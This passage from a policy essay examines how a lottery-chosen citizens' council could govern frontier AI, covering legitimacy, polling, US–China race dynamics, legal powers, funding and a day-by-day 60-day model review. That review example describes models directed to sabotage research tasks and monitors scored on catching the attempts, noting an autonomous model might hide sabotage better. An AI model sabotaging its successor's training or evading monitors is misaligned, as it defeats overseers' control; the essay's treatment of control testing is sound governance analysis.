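The council should never use a developer's model to review that developer. It should give important documents to models from at least two other companies and have its staff look into any differences between the results. Every statement in a summary should point to the passage it came from, so that members can check a few at random. For confidential files, the council would need an open model running on its own computers, to avoid putting one company's secrets on a rival's servers. Open models lag some months behind the best ones, but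 the council doesn't need the best model to compare two versions of a safety policy.

Members should also question developers and evaluators in person. The Cambridge board's members could see when a scientist hesitated or when two scientists contradicted each other. A summary of the testimony would have saved them weeks, but they would have had to rely on someone else's judgment of which disagreements were important.

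## Why would the public, companies and rival states accept its decisions?

A council that understood the evidence and decided in time would still need others to follow its decisions. The public would have to accept rules that only about a hundred of them had discussed. Companies would have to give up revenue, and governments would have to believe that their rivals were obeying the same rules.

### Input, throughput and output

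Fritz Scharpf traced legitimacy, meaning a right to decide, to two sources: the say people have in decisions (input) and how well the decisions serve them (output). In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt (2012) added the process in between, which she calls "throughput" and judges by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation with interest groups.

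A body can have public input, a sound process or good results without having all three. ICANN's election in 2000 gave internet users real input, but the registration process was chaotic. The Cambridge board ran a careful process and reached a result that lasted, although one official had picked its members. A secret committee of engineers might write excellent safety rules without public input or an open process.

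The sources also affect one another. Schmidt warns that incompetent, corrupt or biased practices cast doubt on input and output as well. If a council's staff hid evidence from half its members, people would have reason to distrust even a sensible decision.

A council on frontier AI would find it hard to earn legitimacy through its results (output). If it delayed a model and no disaster followed, nobody could tell whether the delay had prevented one, while the drawbacks of the delay would be obvious. The council would therefore depend unusually heavily on representing the public well (input) and following fair, open procedures (throughput).

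### Lafont's objection to deciding by lottery

A lottery is weakest on input. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving binding power to a few randomly chosen people is a "shortcut" that bypasses political debate among everyone else. Her *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) says this requires the rest of the public to defer blindly, with no reason to expect the chosen few to decide as the public would have after thinking about the question with the relevant information.

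A voter who picked candidates by tossing a coin would be deferring blindly in this sense, but an ordinary voter who knows nothing about AI is not, because she has chosen someone who seems to share her values. Lafont also denies that consent solves the problem, since people who authorised a dictator would not be living in a democracy, even if they could later change their minds. So a statute setting up a council would give it legal authority but would not fully answer her objection.

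Suppose a council of 100 votes 55 to 45 to let a company release a model. An outsider without a settled view seems to have more reason to believe that the 55 share her values than that the 45 do, though Lafont thinks outsiders have no such reason. If 60% of the public would favour the release after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 100 would produce a majority for it about 97% of the time, and a typical outsider would have a 60% chance of agreeing. Lafont accepts a similar example from the philosopher Robert Goodin, in which someone defers to the majority because that gives her the best chance of getting her way.

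Her objection is much stronger for people who already know that their values are unusual. Someone who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence can expect to lose most votes on a representative council, and will take little comfort in the members' resemblance to the population. Lafont argues that the majority owes such people reasons they can examine and contest, even if it thinks these people are very wrong.

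Landemore defends lottery-chosen bodies in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that elections favour unusually confident and well-connected people, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of holding power, so citizens would take turns governing over time. She also thinks that a group of people with varied backgrounds solves problems better than a more uniform group does.

The argument about taking turns works better for a system with many assemblies than for a single council. If an American council replaced 33 members a year, about 2,000 people would serve over 60 years, so an adult's lifetime chance of serving would be roughly 1 in 130,000. The argument from variety is more useful for a single council, but it is about the quality of decisions, and a more varied council does not give outsiders any more say.

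Another reply is that outsiders needn't defer blindly if they can watch and intervene. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) proposes pairing a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one, so the public could scrutinise a bill when it reached the elected chamber.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Lafont supports assemblies that help the public make up its own mind. Campaigners could cite an assembly's findings against a government, and voters could read its reasons before a referendum. An assembly could also examine new or uncertain issues that most people haven't yet considered, such as frontier AI. Lafont even accepts giving assemblies some power to decide. She praises a scheme in which citizens submit proposals to an assembly, which sends those it approves to parliament and drops the rest.

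This points to a middle position in which the council advises an elected body or triggers a wider vote, as happened with abortion in Ireland. That answers most of Lafont's objection, but referendums are too slow to hold on every model when one company finishes three in about three months. A legislature or a public vote could instead approve general limits, which the council could then apply to particular models. Outsiders would know those limits beforehand, so they would defer to the council much less blindly.

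### Why not leave it to legislatures?

Elected legislatures already represent the public, and voters can remove their members. A council chosen by lottery has a weaker claim to represent the public than Congress does, so critics can fairly ask why anyone should add one.

The usual reply is that legislatures are slow and exposed to lobbying. Austin cites gridlock in Congress, and Rose argues that industry interests and a shortage of AI expertise in government can easily cause paralysis. He points to Colorado, which repealed and replaced its landmark AI law. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, says in Stefanotti's podcast *Citizens Assemblies* that members chosen by lottery don't have to think about re-election or campaign money, which removes much of the reason for lobbying.

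That argument is only partly convincing. A lobbyist who can't fund a member's campaign can still try to influence the people who write the briefing papers or choose the experts. The public also can't vote out a member who can't seek re-election.

A council would still need a slow legislature to pass a law giving it binding power, but passing one law is easier than passing a new one for every generation of models. Britain's Parliament took years to permit mitochondrial donation, and since then the fertility regulator, the HFEA, has decided individual cases without going back to Parliament. The case for a council is strongest when it makes repeated decisions like these under rules that elected politicians have approved.

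### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Americans want more regulation of AI than they have. According to Austin, a *Wall Street Journal* poll found 57% in favour of immediate federal regulation and 63% in favour of pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

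The Quinnipiac result is more persuasive because the question mentioned a downside, slower AI development. But that downside is vague, and respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a delayed medicine or a Chinese lead. The 63% is harder to interpret, since people may dislike data centres for reasons unrelated to dangerous models, such as the effect on their electricity bills.

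The polls are less clear about who should be in charge. Rose reported in June that nearly eight in ten Americans thought it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation. He also cites a survey in which people trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to handle AI guardrails. Democrats and independents trusted the federal government significantly less than Republicans did. Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls can give only broad indications, and that it remains an open question what sort of regulation people want and from whom.

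People who trust independent experts may not trust a council of ordinary citizens, so it would help if the council visibly took expert advice. But citizens' assemblies are popular in principle. DemNext cites a 2020 Pew survey of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, in which an average of 77% thought it important for governments to create assemblies where citizens debate issues and make recommendations about national laws.

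Support for global bodies is weaker. UNPA Campaign's *Global survey reinforces case for a UN Parliamentary Assembly* (2026) reports a survey in 101 countries in which 40% favoured a "citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues", 27% were opposed and 33% were neutral. *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (2024), a study of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, found that most saw no major lack of democracy at the global level. Advocates of a world assembly on AI would therefore have to persuade many people that there is a problem to solve.

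### Would people accept a decision they disliked?

People readily accept decisions they agree with, so the useful test of a council is how people react to decisions they oppose. In an experiment reported in *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 people in Ireland whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week, then described an imaginary decision that went against each person's answer. Some people read that a citizens' assembly had considered the question first, and that the final decision either followed or rejected its advice. The researchers also varied whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

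Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, gave 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, mock newspaper articles about how to spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, an assembly of 50 residents chosen by lottery had recommended two measures to the Flemish government. The table shows how each scenario changed people's ratings of the process's fairness and their willingness to accept the decision. Each row uses a decision made without an assembly as the baseline, except the last, which uses a decision by parliament.

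| | Ireland: fairness (0–10) | Ireland: acceptance (0–10) | Flanders: fairness (1–7) | Flanders: acceptance (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assembly's advice followed | +0.96 | +0.58 | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Assembly's advice rejected | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Referendum | +1.49 | +1.17 | Not tested | Not tested |

An assembly made an unwelcome decision somewhat easier to accept when the final decision followed its advice, but in Ireland a referendum had a considerably larger effect. This difference fits Lafont's view that people want a say of their own, and supports combining a council with a wider vote on the most important limits.

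Experiments have had different results when a government ignores its assembly. In Flanders, ignoring the assembly did more harm than not holding one, whereas people in Ireland still thought the process slightly fairer than if there had been no assembly. Irish people had already seen their governments adopt some assemblies' proposals and ignore others, so they may have expected less.

The Flemish researchers also found that when the government adopted only one of the two recommendations, support was 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than with no assembly. They treat this result as exploratory, but it matters because about half of the assemblies in the OECD's data had only some of their recommendations implemented. A government that sets up an AI council and adopts only the advice it likes could end up less trusted than before.

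A council would find it harder to win over people with strong opinions. *Perception of the Legitimacy of Citizens' Assemblies in Deeply Divided Places* found that people in Northern Ireland supported letting an assembly settle major political deadlocks, even when they disagreed with its decision, though people with strong ideological views were less supportive. In 15 Western European countries, support for assemblies often depended on whether people expected a result they favoured, according to People Powered's *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*. AI has not yet divided people as deeply as Northern Ireland's constitutional status, so a council might gain acceptance more easily now than after a few bitter disputes.

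The Irish experiment is more encouraging about distrustful people, since most of the assembly's positive effect came from those with little trust in politicians. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies* reports that people trust these assemblies more when those most affected have a bigger say. An AI council might therefore gain support by reserving some seats for people whose jobs are most exposed to AI, although that would make it less representative.

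All these experiments measured reactions to a few paragraphs about an imaginary decision. Advocates sometimes expect much larger effects in real life. Rose cites a finding by Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, that new forms of public participation helped raise trust in government there from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and had very few covid deaths in 2020, so participation probably explains only a small part of the increase.

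### What would make a company comply?

A company may accept a council's decisions to avoid losing customers. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 Americans selected by lottery. After three months of training, the members would choose three model constitutions from a pool written by developers, researchers and members of the public. Any company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Companies could legally refuse, but few would want to lose the government's business.

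This could work well for a model's values. Frazier acknowledges that a company could still sell other models trained to different standards, but he expects large firms and nonprofits to prefer the version the government uses. The incentive would be much weaker for decisions about pace. If delaying a model meant losing the market to a rival, a company might sensibly give up its government contracts instead.

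To accept a decision to slow AI development, a company mainly needs to know that its competitors will slow down too. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed slowing down in September 2026, and Elon Musk agreed, but none of them could be sure the others would do it.

### The race as a stag hunt

In their September article on the pace of frontier AI, Landemore and Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, describe a race among American companies within a race between the United States and China. Developers' and officials' main argument against binding rules is that China would win, so ending the race between states would remove the companies' best excuse for opposing them.

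Landemore and Tang compare such races to a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so he chases a hare only when he stops trusting the others. Many people instead see such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does.

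The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the American result first in each pair.

| | China slows | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The United States slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the United States does better by slowing too (4 rather than 3). If China races, the United States does better by racing (2 rather than 0). Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects from the other. Suppose Washington thinks China will slow with probability *p*. Slowing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

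Inspections could help by raising *p* and by giving early warning of cheating, which would make misplaced trust less harmful. If a quick response raised the worst result from 0 to 1, Washington would need to be only 50% confident.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the two countries need reassurance rather than a world government. Reassurance requires technical verification and a witness that all sides find credible. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could check a company's pace. But the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust what the evaluators report. Landemore and Tang therefore want an independent global citizens' assembly to serve as the witness.

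Such an assembly is feasible. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, made a similar case and noted that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, which would first discuss climate change. According to Democracy Without Borders, a 2026 assembly on food and climate brought together 105 people from about 60 countries, who met by video twice a week for seven weeks. However, they did not have to discuss military secrets, and no great power had to trust them.

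### What if a state would rather win?

The argument fails if a government values winning more than a shared slowdown. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness would make no difference, because a government would do better by racing even if it were sure its rival had slowed.

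Some American officials talk as if this were their position. Austin quotes one at the FTC as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated, and that his adviser David Sacks told the developers they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's call to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

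These statements don't settle the question, since a government that was only afraid of falling behind would also talk about winning. A government's response to a concrete offer of mutual inspection would be better evidence.

Officials' preferences also depend on how dangerous they think AI is. Landemore and Tang value a shared slowdown highly because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. An official who thinks catastrophe very unlikely has no reason to agree, and would need evidence of the danger before any reassurance about rivals.

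The two countries' positions also differ because America is ahead, which the table does not show. A slowdown would preserve that lead, which Washington might like and Beijing might not. Amodei has said that companies in democratic countries can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. A slowdown within that limit would give some time for safety work, but Beijing would have to accept staying behind.

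Penalties could make racing less attractive. In her August article, Landemore suggested that states refusing to join a global constitution for AI would lose access to joint safety research, favourable deals on chips and computing power, and diplomatic credibility. These penalties would most hurt countries that depend on others for technology. They would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, or on China, which already faces American restrictions.

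### Could members from closed societies speak freely?

Even if both governments wanted a slowdown, they would have to believe what the assembly told them. China would have about 17 of 100 seats in an assembly that reflected the world's population, and its members might be afraid to contradict their government. Meeting by video would add to that fear, because the authorities could watch members in their homes. Employers and other governments could also put pressure on members.

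Seventeen controlled votes could decide many close questions. A proposal would need 51 of the other 83 votes (61%) to pass if all 17 opposed it, but only 34 (41%) if all 17 supported it. Secret ballots would protect members who disagreed with their government, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether the 17 had voted freely. That doubt would damage a body meant to reassure people, even if nobody had pressured the members.

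It is also unclear what an assembly of ordinary people would witness. Its members can't detect a hidden training run by discussing it, and a rival's intelligence service would rather have data on chips and electricity use. The assembly would be more useful for choosing the inspectors and deciding what level of risk should trigger a slowdown, a threshold companies now set for themselves. If China let the inspectors in, their measurements would not depend on whether an assembly member in Shanghai felt free to speak.

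## What powers and rules would make a council effective and answerable?

Several of the bodies described above had capable members but lacked a rule they needed. DeepMind's reviewers had no power over Alphabet, Meta could rewrite its content policy without telling its Oversight Board, and the EU's Advisory Forum started too late to advise on the AI Omnibus.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list five choices that a designer has to make. They wrote for companies, and most of the answers change for a council that represents the public.

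| Design choice | Options for a company's ethics board | What a public council needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibilities | Advise directors, review releases, check risk management, receive whistleblowers | A list of decisions in law, including training and internal use |
| Legal structure | A team inside the company, or a separate body with a contract | A public body that no company can dissolve |
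| Membership | The company or a formation committee picks the first members | A lottery in which developers have no part |
| Decision rules | Votes that bind only if the company has agreed to that | Majorities and deadlines set in law |
| Resources | Money from the company or from philanthropists | Public money or a compulsory levy |

Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board is more independent if it chooses its own new members. That protects it from the company, but a council that chose its own successors would slowly come to resemble its members instead of the public. They also consider state funding implausible for an ethics board, but it is the obvious source for a council. Even a binding contract gives a board limited power, because the worst legal consequence for a company that breaks it is liability for the breach.

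### A mandate in law and an agenda of its own

A company can write a charter, or a president can sign an order, within weeks, but either can cancel it just as easily. A statute takes much longer to pass, and legislators may weaken it first, but it can bind an unwilling company. The statute should also require an official to run the lottery for council seats on a fixed date each year. Otherwise, a government that dislikes the council can leave its seats empty.

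The statute must say which companies it covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in the newsletter amuseonx. These thresholds spare small companies, but they would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet from the strictest duties.

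Deciding which models should trigger a review is harder. Trump's June executive order told agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for this purpose, according to Internet Governance Project's *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But if a secret score also triggered the council's reviews, nobody outside the government could tell when officials had skipped one.

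Reviews should therefore begin automatically at a published threshold, and a third of the members should be able to open others. A cap of perhaps four extra reviews a year would limit the risk of overload. Long notice periods can also delay reviews. Meta's Oversight Board normally has to give eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person. A council with the same rule would use up 56 days of a 60-day wait before it could meet in person.

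### Information, and an answer by a fixed date

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that companies now admit outside testers one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. A council needs a legal right to the company's internal documents, its evaluators' unredacted reports, and private interviews with staff.

A council with a right to documents may still not get useful ones. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can send information late or hide the important part in a long report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and kept another for itself. The council should be able to demand the version of a document that the company's own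 managers use.

The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would be among the most valuable espionage targets in the world. A lay council can reduce this risk by never holding the models itself. Evaluators can test them on the company's premises and report the findings to council members.

After the council votes, a comply-or-explain rule should require the recipient to answer each recommendation separately, as the council worded it, by a set deadline and with evidence for every refusal. Meta had a deadline for answering its Oversight Board, yet the Board judged that Meta had omitted or reframed 8% of its recommendations. If no answer comes, the recommendation should take effect by default, so that those who want to ignore it gain nothing by staying silent. Officials may respond with standard paragraphs, so a court needs the power to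 send back an answer that gives no real reason.

### Delay or refusal?

A power to delay is easier to justify than a power to refuse, because a mistaken delay lasts only weeks. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them for good.

In the United States, a power to refuse would also raise a constitutional problem. Anyone who exercises significant federal authority must be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department, and council members chosen by lottery would not be. A company would sue over any binding refusal they issued. It would be safer for the council to vote and for a properly appointed regulator to make the formal decision, with a duty to respond to the council.

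Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority biases a board towards inaction. Suppose 60% of the public, after hearing the evidence, would favour extending a model's waiting period. A randomly selected council of 60 people would have a simple majority in favour about 93% of the time, but would reach a two-thirds majority of 40 votes only about 18% of the time. With 70% public support, the chance of reaching 40 votes rises to 76%.

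A 40-vote threshold favours the company if a wait ends unless members vote to extend it, and favours caution if the wait continues until they vote to end it. A two-thirds rule for extensions is reasonable when the law already imposes a minimum wait, because the council then has to act only in unusual cases. A simple majority should be enough to demand documents.

The law should also specify whether a two-thirds majority means two-thirds of all members or only of those present. If it counted only those present and 45 members came, 30 votes, half of the 60-seat council, would pass a motion. Counting all 60 seats avoids this, but then each absence counts as a no vote. Trained substitutes would solve most of that problem.

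### Money, terms and outside interests

Funding the council with an annual grant from the legislature is simple, but politicians can cut the grant after an unpopular decision. An endowment is safest but needs the most money at the start. A compulsory levy on companies falls between the two. Unlike Meta, which funds its Oversight Board voluntarily, companies couldn't stop paying the levy when they disliked a ruling. Meta has promised its board at least $30 million a year, which seems enough for a council too. A 0.12% levy on five companies with $5 billion in revenue each would raise that sum. Parliament or Congress should fix the total, since a council funded by a percentage of revenue would have more to spend whenever the industry grew.

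The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, proposing that no industry money fund the specifications that define "safe" and that companies' contributions pay for shared testing equipment instead. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A levy that companies cannot withhold mostly avoids this conflict of interest, though perhaps not enough to satisfy people who already distrust the companies.

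Members should serve a single three-year term, so that nobody has a reason to please whoever would control reappointment, and a third of them should be replaced each year. They also need decent pay and a right to return to their jobs. Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting. That suits a professor with a salary but not a care worker who would lose shifts.

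Conflict-of-interest rules are hard to write for a council chosen by lottery, because a ban on owning any share in an AI company would exclude everyone whose pension fund holds Google or Nvidia. The rules should cover shares held directly, recent employment and close family, and should stop members from taking a job with a developer for two years after they leave. Staff, advisers and evaluators need stricter rules than members because they choose what the members read. Everyone should declare their interests again each year, since new conflicts can arise after people join. Critics worry about this "composition drift" among the public representatives at FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator.

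Finally, the council should publish its vote totals, its reasons and any dissent on the day it decides. A good dissent gives the regulator an argument to answer and shows outsiders that someone raised their objection. It is less clear whether the council should publish how each member voted. Voters use that record to reward or punish politicians, but they can't re-elect these members, and a lobbyist who had bought a vote could use it to check that the member voted as agreed. A secret ballot seems better, with members free to sign their dissents.

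### Levers that could give its votes force

**Licensing** is the most powerful tool, because a company that needs a licence can't ignore a body that influences whether it gets one. The FRONTIER Act contains a partial version of this. The Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could restrict a company's work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). The assessors would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including when the company uses a model internally. A lay council could decide what level is acceptable.

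Licensing can also shut out competitors. Amuseonx fears that if only three firms qualify as assessors and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage will work like a ban. To address this, the bill provides for a yearly study of the assessor market by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office.

Dario Amodei's legislative plan would create a similar gate. In June he wanted mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). His fuller outline, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

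- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government authority to block an unsafe model
- evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's
- a wait, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before a powerful model may help develop its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further

Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with the law. He still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar objects that slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A council could work under either policy, but it would have much less to decide under a permanent ban.

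Working through **federal procurement** would require less from Congress. Frazier's proposed People's AI Constitution Council would choose the constitutions for models that the federal government buys. Its members would serve two-year terms. They could not draft constitutions themselves, but outsiders could submit a draft if they gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. Later councils could amend the chosen constitutions.

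The council's weak point is its limited control over its own agenda. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests models, would help compile the members' training material and vet the drafts for gaps and undue risks. It would also decide whether new capabilities justified calling the members back. A council that wanted to reopen a constitution after a bad incident would have to wait for CAISI or for the next term. Letting 34 of the 100 members call a meeting would fix this with few drawbacks. Procurement also gives the government little control over how fast companies develop AI, since a company may prefer market leadership to a contract.

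**Shares or board seats** would bring the council inside the company. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company could let its ethics board appoint directors, and a council could have the same right. The law could require this. In Germany, employees elect half the supervisory board of any company with more than 2,000 workers, although the shareholders' side has the casting vote. Directors see plans long before an outside council would. But they owe duties to the company and usually can't repeat what they hear, so the public's directors might be unable to warn the public about a danger they knew of.

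Comparisons with FINRA suggest **an industry body under a public supervisor**. FINRA writes rules for brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve them. The law professor Andrew Tuch stresses this oversight in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026). The article also reports that an AI version would need a statute to avoid accusations that the companies had formed a cartel. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board.

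Demis Hassabis wanted independent experts and developers of open models on his proposed body's board. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The Trump administration considered a similar plan in July (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). The companies' current plan copies FINRA but has no government oversight, which the SEC provides for FINRA.

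In another paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier finds a serious argument for delegating to private experts, since the government has too little expertise and moves too slowly, and other countries may trust an independent tester more than an American agency. But Frazier warns that audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces constitutional barriers. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) likewise allows self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role. A council could fill the public seats on the industry's board and approve any rule that sets an acceptable level of risk, while engineers would still write the test methods.

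**A treaty** would still cover a company that moved its training abroad. There is some demand for one. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, as Amodei notes. But a treaty would probably take years to negotiate, and each government would still need a domestic law to bind its companies. A treaty could usefully set common thresholds and require governments to exchange evaluators' findings, while national councils decided how to respond to the findings.

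Licensing is the best foundation for a council's powers because it covers training and internal use, which matter most and which customers never see. Procurement would be a good first step because it could start while Congress was still debating.

### Who controls the council?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). The same complaint would apply to a council. Schuett and colleagues leave this problem open, except to suggest a "meta oversight board" for all the ethics boards, which would need its own overseer. It would be better to divide control among bodies that are already accountable to someone.

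Courts should check whether the council stayed within its powers, heard the company and gave reasons that fit the evidence. They should not reconsider how much risk is acceptable. They need a short deadline, because a year of litigation over a 30-day delay would be useless to both sides.

**The legislature** should question the council in public every year and be able to overturn its general limits by passing a law, but it should stay out of individual cases. If a committee chairman could reverse a decision on one company's model, the company would lobby him instead of answering the council.

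Auditors such as the GAO can check spending, security, conflicts of interest and missed deadlines. They should also publish what happened after each decision. If ten delayed models turned out to have no serious fault, the public should know, though that wouldn't prove any of the delays was wrong.

Recall is the riskiest control on a council. Schuett and colleagues would allow a member's removal only for a special reason and by a special majority, and never because of the member's substantive decisions. If the public could recall the whole council, a frontier developer could easily pay for a petition drive to remove it, though public recall sounds more democratic.

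An **expiry date** forces a review of whether the council is worth keeping. But if the law lapsed after six years unless Congress renewed it, opponents could end the council by blocking renewal, which they can usually do. It would be better to require an independent review in the sixth year and a vote in Congress on whether to close the council. The council would continue unless Congress voted to close it.

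Controls over a council can each be reasonable but together take away its independence. Suppose one department nominates the members, writes their briefing papers, renews their budget every year and can dismiss them for "poor performance". A member considering a vote against the department would know that it could end her term, cut her staff and choose her successor, so the department might never have to threaten anyone. For this reason, no single office should control appointments, money and dismissal. Checks on members' conduct also do much less harm than checks on their conclusions.

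### A 60-day review, day by day

Suppose Congress has adopted Amodei's waiting period of at least 60 days, extendable to 90, and created a council of 60 residents chosen by lottery. During the wait, a company may use its new model for safety work but not to improve future models. Anthropic already does this voluntarily for 14 days. The company has said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

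The length of the wait makes a large difference over several generations. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

The council also needs an agreed threshold. OpenAI favours one based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In this example, the regulator keeps the text secret and runs the same test on every company's models. OpenAI proposes that a company that wants to pass the first threshold should have to show, above all, that people can monitor its models. In the example, the council decided the year before that a company's monitors must catch at least 99% of a model's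 attempts at sabotage.

| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Evaluators confirm that a model has crossed the threshold, and the wait begins |
| 1–5 | The company hands over its training records, test results and incident logs, and the evaluators certify that the file is complete |
| 6–27 | The evaluators tell copies of the model to sabotage research tasks in a sealed environment, and count how many attempts the company's monitors catch |
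| 28 | All 60 members get the report, and six with security clearance read the unredacted version |
| 30–40 | The council holds public hearings, with closed sessions for secrets |
| 41–49 | Members deliberate in groups of ten and draft a motion, and the company corrects factual errors |
| 50 | The council votes |
| 57 | The regulator must answer |
| 59–66 | The company appeals, and a court rules |
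| 85 | The evaluators report on a second test |
| 90 | The extended wait ends |

The monitors catch 396 of 400 attempts, exactly 99%, and the company says it has passed. The evaluators say that with only 400 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 97.5%. At that rate, the monitors would miss 25 of every 1,000 attempts by the model to sabotage its successor, instead of ten. Whether a borderline pass is good enough is a suitable question for lay members because it depends on how much risk people should bear.

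At the hearings, a company engineer argues that the test is harsher than real use. An evaluator answers that a model acting on its own might hide its sabotage better than one following orders. A doctor describes a drug programme that would benefit from a stronger model. Members ask how much a month's delay would matter. She says it would probably matter little for this drug, but perhaps more if every model were delayed.

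On day 50 the council votes 42 to 16, with two members absent, to pass a motion that calls for the wait to run to day 90, the evaluators to repeat the test with 2,000 attempts, and a person to approve every change the model makes to the code that trains its successor. The 16 publish a dissent, arguing that the company met the limit it was given and that changing the requirement afterwards is unfair. Their argument is strong, and a clearer limit, such as "99% with 95% confidence", would have avoided the dispute.

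The regulator accepts the extension and the new test. It rejects part of the third recommendation, explaining publicly that the model makes thousands of changes a day, too many for anyone to read properly. Instead, it requires human approval for any change that affects monitoring.

The company appeals, arguing that the council changed the limit. The wait continues during the appeal, since the company could otherwise start the work under review. The court upholds the decision because the law lets members consider uncertainty. In the second test, the monitors miss 11 of 2,000 attempts. Even the pessimistic estimate of the share caught is now just above 99%, and the company goes ahead on day 90.

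On this schedule, a council that reviewed one model at a time could complete about seven 50-day reviews a year. Two developers that each finished a model every six weeks would produce about 17 models in that time. The full council should therefore review only the first model to cross each threshold and leave similar models to panels of 15 or 20 members.

### When the company withholds data

Under a fixed 60-day clock, the company could benefit from withholding the logs of its internal use as trade secrets, because each day of argument would leave the evaluators less time. The law should therefore stop the clock until the evaluators certify the file. If the company held out for 25 days, the wait would end on day 85, and the evaluators would still have their full 60 days.

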